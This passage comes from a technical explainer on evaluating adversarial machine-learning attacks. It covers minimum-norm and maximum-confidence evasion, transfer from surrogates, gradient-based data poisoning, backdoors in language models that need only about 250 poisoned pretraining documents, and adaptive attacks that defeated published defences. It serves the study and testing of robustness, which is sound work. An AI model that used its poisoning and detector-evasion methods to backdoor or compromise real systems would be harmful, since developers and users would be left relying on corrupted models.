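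The results may also overstate how well the defence works. The attack's objective favours a large gap between two class scores, but an image passes the rejection rule only if the winning score is also positive. An adaptive attack that sought both a large gap and a positive winning score might have succeeded with smaller changes.

### Maximum confidence or minimum change

Everything so far has been a maximum-confidence attack, which uses the whole budget to make the classifier as wrong as possible. When Szegedy and colleagues studied deep networks, they solved a different problem:

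minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. The result is a minimum-norm attack, which ends just past the decision boundary. In the two-feature example, the nearest point that evades detection is about 0.87 from (4, 3), and its score is barely below zero.

Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial inputs should be changed as little as possible. Szegedy and colleagues used small changes because they wanted to measure how sensitive networks are. A real attacker who can change the input more has no reason to stop at the boundary, where a slight adjustment of the threshold would undo the attack. Suppose the real classifier in the example uses 7.9 instead of 8. The minimum-norm point then scores about 0.1, so the classifier detects it. The point at (3.4, 2.2) scores −0.42 and still evades detection. Nicholas Carlini and David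 Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break several defences that had withstood minimally changed inputs.

Biggio and Roli add that maximum-confidence attacks show how performance falls at each budget, whereas minimum-norm attacks support claims only about an average amount of change. Three years later, both co-authored *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), which instead calls minimum-norm attacks "better suited" to evaluating robustness, because one run gives the accuracy at every budget. A maximum-confidence attack needs a new run for each budget.

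The later paper's argument is stronger on this point. An attack within budget ε can cause an error on an input exactly when the smallest change that causes an error is no larger than ε. If both kinds of attack worked perfectly, they would therefore give the same robust accuracy at every budget. The objection about averages applies when an evaluator reports only the mean distance, but not when they build a curve from the distances for individual inputs.

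Maximum confidence still matters when the exact boundary is uncertain, either because the attacker works from a surrogate classifier, because the designer may move the threshold later, or because the performance measure covers a range of thresholds, as AUC₁₀% does.

### Fast Minimum-Norm, step by step

Earlier minimum-norm attacks were slow or awkward to run. Some minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's confidence, and had to find the right weight for each input by trial and error. Others moved along the decision boundary, which required heavy computation at each step, and one of these attacks had to start from a misclassified input. Pintor and colleagues' Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack instead runs projected gradient descent while adjusting the limit on the size of the change.

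FMN uses the loss L = f_y(x + δ) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x + δ), where y is the true class and δ is the change to the input. L is negative when the classifier is wrong. FMN starts from δ = 0, and each iteration has two parts.

The ε-step sets the current budget according to what the search has found:

- If it has found no error yet, ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q. This estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the classifier as linear near the current point. The norm q is the dual of p: 2 for p = 2, 1 for p = ∞ and ∞ for p = 1.
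- If the classifier is wrong on the current input, FMN saves δ if it is the smallest successful change so far. It then multiplies ε by 1 − γ, and never leaves it larger than that smallest change.
- If the search has found an error before but the classifier is right on the current input, FMN multiplies ε by 1 + γ.

The δ-step moves δ a distance α against the gradient of L, shrinks it to fit within ε if necessary, and clips any feature that has left its permitted range. Both γ and α decrease during the search, so the point crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller steps. FMN returns the smallest successful change it found.

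In the two-feature example, L equals g. At (4, 3) the loss is 4 and the gradient has length 5, so the first estimate of the budget is ε = 4/5 = 0.8. With α = 1, the δ-step ends at (3.52, 2.36), where L = 0.31. The gradient there has length 4.24, so the new budget is 0.8 + 0.31/4.24 = 0.87. The next δ-step reaches about (3.50, 2.29), where L = −0.002. After two iterations, FMN finds an error at almost exactly the smallest possible distance.

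Attacks on real networks take longer. Pintor and colleagues attacked four digit classifiers and three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 1,000 test images for each data set. FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps to come within 10% of its final result. Its clearest advantage was under the ℓ1 norm, and much of that advantage came from being easier to set up. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, with the same settings for all images, FMN's median change was 9.52, compared with 17.13 and 20.48 for two boundary attacks. Tuning every attack separately for each image reduced the three medians to 8.26, 8.62 and 8.79.

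They also compared FMN with projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used maximum-confidence attack on deep networks that follows the same scheme as the 2013 algorithm. On an ImageNet classifier, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.15, PGD succeeded on 61.7% of the images and FMN on 65.8%. FMN matched or beat PGD in all six comparisons. But under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, FMN was only about as good as other minimum-norm attacks, particularly against classifiers trained to resist attack, whose gradients may lead the search in the wrong direction.

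Later work has refined the method. *HO-FMN* (2024) adds an automatic search for good settings and describes a version that starts with an unlimited budget, so that the first steps can explore freely. *Adversarial Frontiers* combines FMN with newer attacks and uses a greedy algorithm to divide a fixed number of queries among them, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the classifier. For a total of 12,000 queries per input, the algorithm chose this division:

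| Norm | Queries given to each attack |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGD_min 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGD_min 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD_min 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

σ-zero is a specialized attack for changing as few features as possible. APGD_min turns an automatically tuned version of PGD into a minimum-norm attack by adjusting the budget much as FMN does. PDGD, PDPGD and ALMA treat the size of the change and the need for an error as a constrained optimization problem, and adjust the balance between them during the search. The figures do not rank the attacks by strength, since the algorithm also favours attacks that succeed where others fail. They do show that no single method is enough for all four norms.

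### When attacks transfer from a surrogate

An attack transfers if it was computed on a surrogate classifier and also works on the real one. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what this depends on. They measure transfer by the target's loss on the altered input, which is higher the more wrong the target is. For a small change, or a target that is close to linear, the increase in loss under an ℓ2 budget ε is approximately

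Δℓ = ε · S · R

S is the length of the target's gradient at the original input. R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With perfect knowledge, R = 1, so the increase cannot exceed ε · S.

Suppose ε = 1 and the target's gradient is (3, 4). An attacker who knows the target can raise the target's loss by 5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) has R = 24/25 = 0.96, so its attack raises the loss by 4.8. A surrogate with gradient (4, −3) has R = 0, so its attack does not raise the target's loss, however well it works on the surrogate.

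The size of the target's gradient also helps explain why tiny changes can fool image classifiers. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the greatest possible increase in the loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The iCub's pictures have 49,152 colour values. If each had a gradient of only 0.01, changing all of them by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the loss by 4.9.

The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies across training samples from the same source. A complex surrogate's loss can have many local optima that depend on its particular training set. An attack that settles in one of these may fail even against the same kind of classifier trained on a different sample. Demontis and colleagues find that simpler surrogates are usually better for computing transferable attacks, because their losses tend to be smoother and more stable.

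To test these ideas, the team trained six types of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. It trained the targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker sent no queries to the target. The team also ran tests on Drebin and face recognition. In the perfect-knowledge tests on digits, the simple version of each differentiable classifier had smaller gradients and resisted attack better than the complex one. Across the experiments, surrogates whose gradients matched the target's more closely produced more successful attacks.

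Demontis and colleagues used maximum-confidence attacks throughout, because these are more likely to evade the target classifier when its boundary differs slightly from the surrogate's. For nonlinear classifiers, they also ran each attack from a second starting point to reduce the risk of ending in a poor local optimum. This point was a random sample of the opposite class, moved to the nearest point within the budget.

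A surrogate can be useful even when the evaluator knows the target completely. Biggio and Roli describe a defence called distillation that made a network's own gradients useless to an attacker, but attacks computed on a smoother surrogate defeated the defence.

An evaluator can compare R across any surrogates, but S and the variance of the loss are comparable only between classifiers of the same type. For example, a linear SVM with a larger gradient than a neural network is not necessarily easier to evade. The analysis also assumes that the attacker knows the features, so it does not cover cases like the partly hidden digit images of Suciu and colleagues.

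## Evaluating attacks on the training data

An evasion attacker searches for a better input to a fixed classifier, whereas in a poisoning attack the classifier changes every time the attacker alters a training point, so the attacker has to work out how the learning algorithm will respond. The intrusion-detection evaluation avoided this problem by adding copies of known attacks, but finding the most damaging training points requires a search that includes the training process.

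### A problem with two levels

Biggio and Roli write this search as a bilevel optimization problem, in which one optimization contains another:

maximize L(D_val, w*) over D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

where w* minimizes J(D_tr ∪ D_c′, w) over w

In the second line, the learner trains as usual on the clean data D_tr mixed with the poisoning points D_c′, choosing the parameters w* that minimize its objective J, usually the training loss plus a penalty on large weights. In the first line, the attacker chooses the poisoning points that maximize the trained classifier's loss L on D_val, a set of clean validation samples. The attacker uses separate data because the aim is to cause errors on future inputs, which errors on the training set predict poorly.

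This version is error-generic. An attacker who wants particular errors relabels validation samples with the desired wrong classes and minimizes the loss on the validation set instead. Samples on which the classifier's behaviour should be preserved keep their true labels.

The evaluator also needs a third set of clean data for testing. The attacker has tuned the poisoning points on D_val, so the error there is a biased estimate of the damage.

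### Following the gradient through training

A hypothetical learner has a single parameter w, which it sets to the average of its training values to minimize J = ½ Σ(w − xᵢ)². The clean values are 1, 2 and 3, so w is 2. The attacker adds a poisoning point x_c = 4, which moves w to 2.5. With one validation value of 2, the attacker's objective is then L = (w − 2)² = 0.25.

The formula for L does not contain x_c. An attacker who treated w as fixed would find a gradient of zero and have no idea where to move the point. The poisoning point affects L only by changing w, so the attacker needs the chain rule:

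dL/dx_c = (dL/dw) · (dw/dx_c)

The first factor is 2(2.5 − 2) = 1. The second is how much the retrained parameter changes when the poisoning point moves, and it is the harder one to compute for a real classifier. The attacker can get it from the optimality condition that the derivative of J is zero after training. Here that condition is 4w − 6 − x_c = 0, and differentiating it with respect to x_c gives dw/dx_c = 1/4. The gradient is therefore 0.25, so increasing x_c increases L. At x_c = 5, w is 2.75 and L rises to 0.56.

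For a classifier with many parameters, the same steps give

∇L = −(∇ₓ∇_w J)(∇²_w J)⁻¹ ∇_w L

where ∇²_w J is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. (If the decision function itself contains training points, as in a kernel SVM, there is an additional direct term.)

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applies this method to SVMs. Training sorts an SVM's samples into three groups: those exactly on the margin around the decision boundary, those that violate the margin, and those beyond it, which don't affect the solution. As long as no sample changes group, the solution varies smoothly with the poisoning point, and the optimality conditions give its rate of change. The attack starts with a copy of a training sample with its label flipped, then repeatedly moves this point a small step along the gradient and retrains the SVM.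 Like gradient-based evasion, it may stop at a local optimum.

Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. A network with 450,000 parameters would need a matrix of about 200 billion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached the exact optimum, but engineers usually stop training a neural network before that point.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, replaced the optimality condition with the training steps themselves. In the example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 updates w by

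w ← w − 0.1(4w − 6 − x_c)

Each step multiplies dw/dx_c by 0.6 and adds 0.1. Starting from zero, the derivative reaches 0.231 after five steps and 0.248 after ten, close to the exact 0.25. The attacker can therefore get a useful gradient from incomplete training. Working backwards through the steps normally requires storing the parameters from each one, which takes too much memory for a large network. The back-gradient method instead recovers the parameters by running the updates in reverse. It works for any learner that updates its parameters smoothly.

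### Digits, spam and random label flips

In the 2012 experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to distinguish the digits 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images per digit. A single poisoning point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search started from a mislabelled image, so the 2–5% error already included the effect of one random label flip.

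Biggio and colleagues qualified that result in their 2014 chapter on SVMs. The single points were the best of five searches from different starting images. When the researchers ran each search only once and averaged over many training sets, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to cause an error of 15–20%. A rational attacker would restart the search, so the earlier result may be nearer to the worst case. But results varied widely between these small training sets, and the average better indicates what an attacker without restarts can usually achieve.

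Random label flips are a useful baseline because they show how much of the damage comes from wrong labels alone. Biggio and Roli plotted curves for back-gradient poisoning and for randomly mislabelled points against a softmax classifier, a form of logistic regression for several classes. They trained the classifier on 200 images of the digits 0, 4 and 9 and used 2,000 validation and test images.

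Muñoz-González and colleagues ran the comparison with all ten digits and 1,000 training images. Poisoning slightly under 6% of the data almost doubled the error of logistic regression, and did much more damage than random flips. The table gives the error at particular poisoning levels in the 2012 and 2017 experiments:

| Classifier and task | Clean training samples | Poisoned share | Error under optimized poisoning |
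|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, pairs of digits, best of five searches | 100 | 1% | 15–20% |
| Linear SVM, pairs of digits, average | 100 | 4–6% or more | 15–20% |
| Logistic regression, spam | 100 | 15% | Up to 30% |
| Logistic regression, digits 1, 5 and 6 | 1,000 | 1% | 4.3% |

In the last row the error was 2% without poisoning and 2.1% with random label flips, so nearly all of the increase came from the optimization.

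Overall error can hide a successful attack. In another test, the attacker wanted the classifier to misread 8s as 3s. Poisoning less than 4% of the training data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and left the other digits largely unaffected. If 8s make up a tenth of the images, the overall error rises by only about 3 percentage points. Evaluations of error-specific attacks should therefore report the error for each class.

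The same team also attacked a convolutional neural network, a type of deep network for images, but its error did not increase significantly. They suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, at least when under 1% of the data is poisoned. However, a weak search for poisoning samples would produce the same result, and the team had not tested deep networks extensively.

How well the attacks transferred depended on the surrogate classifier. On spam and ransomware, poisoning points computed against one linear classifier harmed another about as much, and a small neural network less. Points computed against the neural network did much less harm to the linear classifiers. On digits, points computed against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network. An evaluator who simulates an attacker's limited knowledge with only one surrogate may therefore underestimate the harm an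 attacker could do with a better one.

### Backdoors need more than one score

Attacks that raise the general error violate availability, and the model's owner will probably notice them. A backdoor attack is a poisoning attack that violates integrity by making the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark on a road sign or a phrase in a prompt. In lecture slides, Biggio explains that the attacker places mislabelled training points in a region far from the rest of the data. The model learns the attacker's label there, and its behaviour elsewhere barely changes.

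Ordinary test data contain no triggers, so test accuracy reveals nothing about a backdoor. The rate at which the trigger works isn't enough either. A broken model that gives the attacker's chosen answer to every input would score 100%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, use three measures, here for a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German:

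- Clean accuracy is the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model does not switch.
- Attack success rate is the share of outputs with the trigger in which it does.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of outputs with a similar but different phrase in which it does not switch.

A precise backdoor scores close to 100% on all three. The third measure shows whether the model has learned the trigger itself or reacts to anything resembling it. For backdoors added in later training, Souly and colleagues also ran standard capability tests and compared the results with those from a model trained without poison. Without that comparison, an evaluator cannot tell whether a low score comes from the attack or from ordinary training.

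### Percentage or number of samples?

The horizontal axis of a poisoning curve usually shows the percentage of poisoned training data. This percentage needs a definition, because adding 20 poisoning points to 100 clean samples gives 20% of the clean data but 16.7% of the resulting training set. In a tutorial for the software library SecML, *Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on MNIST dataset*, poisoning cuts an SVM's accuracy from 93.6% to 45.4%. The number of poisoning points is 50 in the text but 10 in the code. With 100 clean samples, 50 points would be a third of the training set, and 10 would be 9%.

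Applying a percentage to a training set of another size causes a larger problem. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, uses text collected mostly from the public web. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data.

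Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying model size and the amount of training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, spread at random through the data. They used three random seeds for each setting, training 72 models in total.

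The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger for 300 prompts. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100, the attack did not succeed.

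These 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An evaluator who tested only the smallest model and assumed that the percentage stayed constant would predict that an attack on the largest required about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the actual number. Reporting that the attack requires 0.0035% of the data would therefore give the designer false confidence that a larger training set is harder to poison. A larger training set also gives an attacker more places to insert documents.

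In further tests, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Whether the language-switching backdoor was installed successfully again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The same held when they fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) another model, with 8 billion parameters, on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. However, when they put many poisoned samples in each batch (the group of examples used for one training step), installing the backdoor took more of them. The researchers suspect that a model must train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps to learn the backdoor.

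The number of poisoned examples does not always determine by itself whether an attack works. *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) fine-tuned models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model with 8 billion parameters did so with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400. In tests with 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, adding clean examples weakened the effect once the total passed 64,000, when a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. At least in this setting, adding clean data therefore matters when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum needed, and much less above it.

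The goal of the attack also affects which axis is more informative. In the averaging example, one poisoning point among four training values moves w as far as 100 identical points among 400, provided the clean average is the same, so the damage depends on the percentage of poisoned points. A trigger phrase, by contrast, rarely occurs in clean text, so additional clean documents contain little that contradicts the backdoor. This may partly explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples.

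Studies of general damage to a model still measure the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets the poison as a share of training tokens and measures how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text than an unpoisoned one. Because this outcome differs from a hidden backdoor, the paper's use of percentages does not contradict the finding that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned samples.

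The older curves are still valid for the training sets on which researchers measured them. When the clean set has 100 images, readers can easily convert a percentage into a count, but the same percentage may not hold for a million images. A new evaluation should vary the number of poisoned samples and the size of the clean set separately, and report both. The designer can then estimate how many documents an attacker could realistically insert, which is easier than estimating a share of the whole web.

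Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. Their figure of 250 documents therefore applies to installing a backdoor during pretraining, and a finished product may be harder to compromise.

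### How realistic are poisoning tests?

The 2012 attack assumed that the attacker knew the training data and chose the labels of the injected points. Biggio and colleagues called the first assumption generally unrealistic and the second an important practical limitation. Spam filters, for example, take their labels from users, so an attacker can send any message but cannot ensure that the recipients will mark it as legitimate. An evaluator should therefore restrict Φ(D_c) to points that would receive the desired label.

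Some systems let outsiders supply labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues cite PDFRate, an online malware detector that lets users confirm or reject its verdicts. Biggio and Roli cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught Tay to make racist remarks without solving a bilevel optimization problem, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because of those remarks.

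A realistic test also includes the checks that a designer would run on training data. One common check is data sanitization, which removes unusual points before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks to get past several such filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. A test that used only obvious outliers would have missed this weakness.

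For years, researchers could not easily compare results from different studies. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* found that the literature lacked controlled comparisons. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), by the Cagliari group and its collaborators, later reviewed over 100 papers, focusing mostly on computer vision. Their shorter article, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning: Are We There Yet?* (2022), described research as still at a very early stage and named two gaps that affect evaluation: attacks were hard to scale to large models, and few were designed against particular defences.

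The pretraining experiments of 2025 have narrowed the first gap for simple backdoors, but they didn't optimize the poisoned documents. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) studies how an attacker can choose the most effective set of poisoned examples for fine-tuning, and finds that defences tested against random or simple choices can look far safer than they are. The search takes about 76 hours on one graphics processor for a small benchmark, and an evaluator can include this computing requirement in the attacker model. Benchmarks still commonly use simple attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two representative attacks and leaves optimized poisoning and partial attacker knowledge to future work.

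Average success rates can also mislead. Many tests of targeted poisoning pick inputs at random, try to get each one misclassified and report the mean success rate. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that this mixes easy and hard targets. A rate of 50% could mean that attacks succeed half the time on every input, or that they always succeed on half the inputs and never on the rest. The paper predicts how hard a target is from how the model's predictions for it change during training on clean data, without running an attack. Attacks were much less effective on the targets it predicted to be hard than the usual averages suggest.

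The paper recommends measuring attacks on the hardest targets and protecting the most vulnerable ones first. Which targets matter more depends on whether the attacker needs one particular input misclassified or can pick the easiest of many, and an average over random targets describes neither case well.

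## Checking that the attack was strong enough

An evaluator measures the damage done by the best attack they found, which may be much weaker than the best attack the budget allows. If a classifier is 60% accurate under a simulated attack, its true robust accuracy on those inputs is at most 60%. A weak attack therefore makes the classifier look safer than it is, and even if every attack the evaluator tries fails, another might still succeed.

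For the same reason, the search must come close to the best attack for a perfect-knowledge test to give the upper bound on damage that Biggio and Roli describe. Suppose the best attack would cut accuracy from 95% to 5%, but the search only cuts it to 60%. An attacker with a good surrogate might then cut it to 30%, far below the supposed worst case of 60%.

Running several attacks gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy, provided the evaluator combines them input by input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises counting an input as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it. For example, one attack might fool a classifier on inputs 1 to 60 out of 100, and another on inputs 41 to 90. Separately they give robust accuracies of 40% and 50%, but together they give 10%.

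### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail because the classifier's gradient gives the search no useful direction, even though adversarial inputs exist within the budget. This problem, called gradient masking, made the neural networks in the 2013 PDF malware experiments look robust.

Suppose a classifier gives an input with a single feature x the score g(x) = 3 − x, and labels it malicious if the score is above zero. A malicious sample at x = 1 scores 2, and the attacker may change x by up to 3. The gradient is −1 everywhere, so gradient descent increases x until it reaches the limit of 4, where the score is −1 and the sample evades detection.

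The designer now rounds the score to two decimal places. This changes almost no labels, and a sample at x = 4 still evades detection. But the rounded score is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search never leaves x = 1. An evaluator who relied on this attack would report that the classifier had resisted it.

An attacker can easily bypass the rounding by comparing scores. The score is 2.00 at x = 1 and 1.90 at x = 1.1, so the slope is about −1, and the attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient to find it. An attacker who knows the classifier can also leave out the rounding when computing the gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to show that attacks with access to the gradient are not always stronger than attacks that see only the scores.

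Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can mask gradients, and a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence has jumps, like the rounding above, or causes numerical errors. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get its output, but substitutes a smooth approximation for the faulty part when computing the gradient. This is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For a filter that removes noise and returns nearly the same image, the attacker can pretend that it returns exactly the same image.
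- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence makes random changes to the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the input through a long sequence of computations, and the product of many derivatives becomes too small or too large to use. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient need not pass through the whole sequence.

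### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, all claimed to be robust against attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the budgets the designers had set. The other two, whose claims held up, used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels.

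Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen later defences, almost all of which had been through such a test, and got past every one using techniques that were already well known. The table shows some of the results from both studies:

| Defence | Retested | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy under stronger attack | Weakness of the original test |
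|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values encoded as strings of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% | The attack handled the encoding poorly |
| Random resizing and padding of images | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% | The attack covered only a few random patterns |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more typical ones | 2018 | 46% | 9% | No attack on the complete system |
| Networks combined through an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | Under 5% | Numerical errors spoiled the gradient |
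| Ensemble of deliberately varied networks | 2020 | 48% | 0% | The attack stopped after 10 steps |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% | The gradient was valid only very close to the input |
| One detector per class, trained on attacked images | 2020 | 55% | 37% | The attack's objective did not match its goal |

The budgets and data sets differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences, but they show how large the error from a weak attack can be. Training on a weak attack can also leave a classifier less robust. At the same budget, adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy, while adversarial training with the pixel encoding gave 30%. The combined classifier did worse because it had learned only from the weaker attack.

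### Designing an attack for one defence

One of the thirteen defences adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the noise shifts the classifier's scores towards another class more than usual. It catches both main kinds of ordinary attack. A maximum-confidence attack produces unusually extreme scores, which noise makes much less extreme. A minimum-norm attack ends so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the label. The designers reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks.

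An attacker who knows how the detector works can aim for an image that behaves like an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues chose an unaltered image x_t from another class and searched for a change that minimized

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

where z(x) is the list of the classifier's scores for all classes. The altered image x′ then gets a wrong label with ordinary confidence. The detector caught 17% of these attacks. When the researchers also averaged over the noise during the search, it caught none, and every attack still fooled the classifier.

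A badly chosen objective can make an attack fail even if the search works perfectly. The last defence in the table picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers simulated an attacker who maximizes the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 4 and the best wrong class scores 2. An attack that raises both by 3 increases this objective from 2 to 5, but the label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one wrong class relative to the others, tried each wrong class in turn, and kept the best result. An evaluator should therefore check that a higher value of the objective always brings the attack closer to success.

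### A checklist

Carlini and colleagues, who worked at Google, MIT and the University of Tübingen, compiled a list of checks, each of which would have exposed a flaw in some earlier evaluation. Many of them compare two attacks when the evaluator knows in advance which should do better:

| Check | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the size of the change | The attack succeeds on every input | The search gets stuck |
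| Increase the budget | The success rate never falls | The attack is flawed |
| Double the number of steps | The success rate hardly changes | The search had not finished |
| Compare many steps with a single step | Many steps do better | The search stops at a poor local optimum |
| Try attacks that use only the classifier's outputs, or a surrogate | They do worse than gradient-based attacks | Gradient masking |
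| Try at least 10,000 random changes per input | They find no errors that the other attacks missed | The other attacks are too weak |
| Fix the random choices of a randomized defence | The attack succeeds | The attack has a fault unrelated to randomness |
| Attack a similar classifier without the defence | The attack succeeds | The attack code is faulty |

The first check, for pixel values between 0 and 1, is whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the attacker can change each pixel by 0.5. A change of that size can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The designers of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit. They cited the steep fall in accuracy at smaller limits as evidence against gradient masking, but the accuracy remaining at 0.5 showed that the attack was failing.

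Comparing attacks with different levels of access would have shown that the pixel encoding had not been tested with a strong enough attack. The designers' own attack, which had full access, left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial inputs computed on a surrogate model reduced it to 67%.

Even when doubling the steps no longer improves an attack, a much stronger one may exist, as Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the ensemble of varied networks shows. Tripling the step size cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Running the search three times per image, from different random starting points, lowered accuracy to 7%. A different kind of attack, which follows the decision boundary, reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

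Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, since an ineffective defence could pass every check and an effective one might fail some. They ask evaluators to work out why a defence might stop existing attacks and then change the attacks accordingly. They also recommend releasing the code and the trained model, because others may find an attack the evaluator missed.

### Indicators of Attack Failure

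The Cagliari group, working with Carlini, turned part of this advice into automatic tests. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, identify six ways in which a gradient-based attack can fail, and give a test and a remedy for each:

| Failure | Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use BPDA |
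| Stochastic gradients | Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average under tiny random changes | Use EOT |
| Implementation error | Discarded success | The final point fails, but an earlier point in the search succeeded | Return the best point found |
| Search does not converge | Unfinished search | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last 10 steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
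| Attack is not adaptive | Transfer failure | The attack fools the surrogate but not the real classifier | Include every part of the defence in the objective |
| Search cannot reach an error | Unlimited attack fails | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the objective |

At the time, four popular libraries of attack code had this implementation error. They contained versions of the PGD attack that returned the last point of the search, even if the search had found a successful attack earlier.

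Two of the indicators need a formula. To detect an unstable loss, the evaluator draws s random points very close to the input, usually 100, and computes

V = (1/s) Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, with a maximum of 1

L₀ is the loss at the input and Lᵢ the loss at the i-th random point. To detect an unfinished search, the evaluator records the lowest loss found so far at every step (the attack here minimizes its loss) and computes

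D = (improvement in the last k steps) / (improvement over the whole search)

The indicator triggers if D is at least 1%, with k = 10. If the lowest loss fell from 2.0 to −1.0 over 100 steps and was −0.7 after step 90, then D = 0.3/3.0 = 10%, so the attack needs more steps.

The evaluator first checks a small number of inputs for a missing gradient or an unstable loss, because either would make a full attack pointless. After fixing these problems, the evaluator runs the attack on all inputs, checks for the next three failures, applies the remedies and repeats the attack where necessary. If the attack still fails and the other checks have found no problem, the evaluator finally runs it with an unlimited budget.

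Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven defences, using 100 test inputs for each, so one percentage point is one input:

| Defence | Original robust accuracy | After the remedies | Indicators triggered by the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 95% | 1% | Missing gradient; unlimited attack fails |
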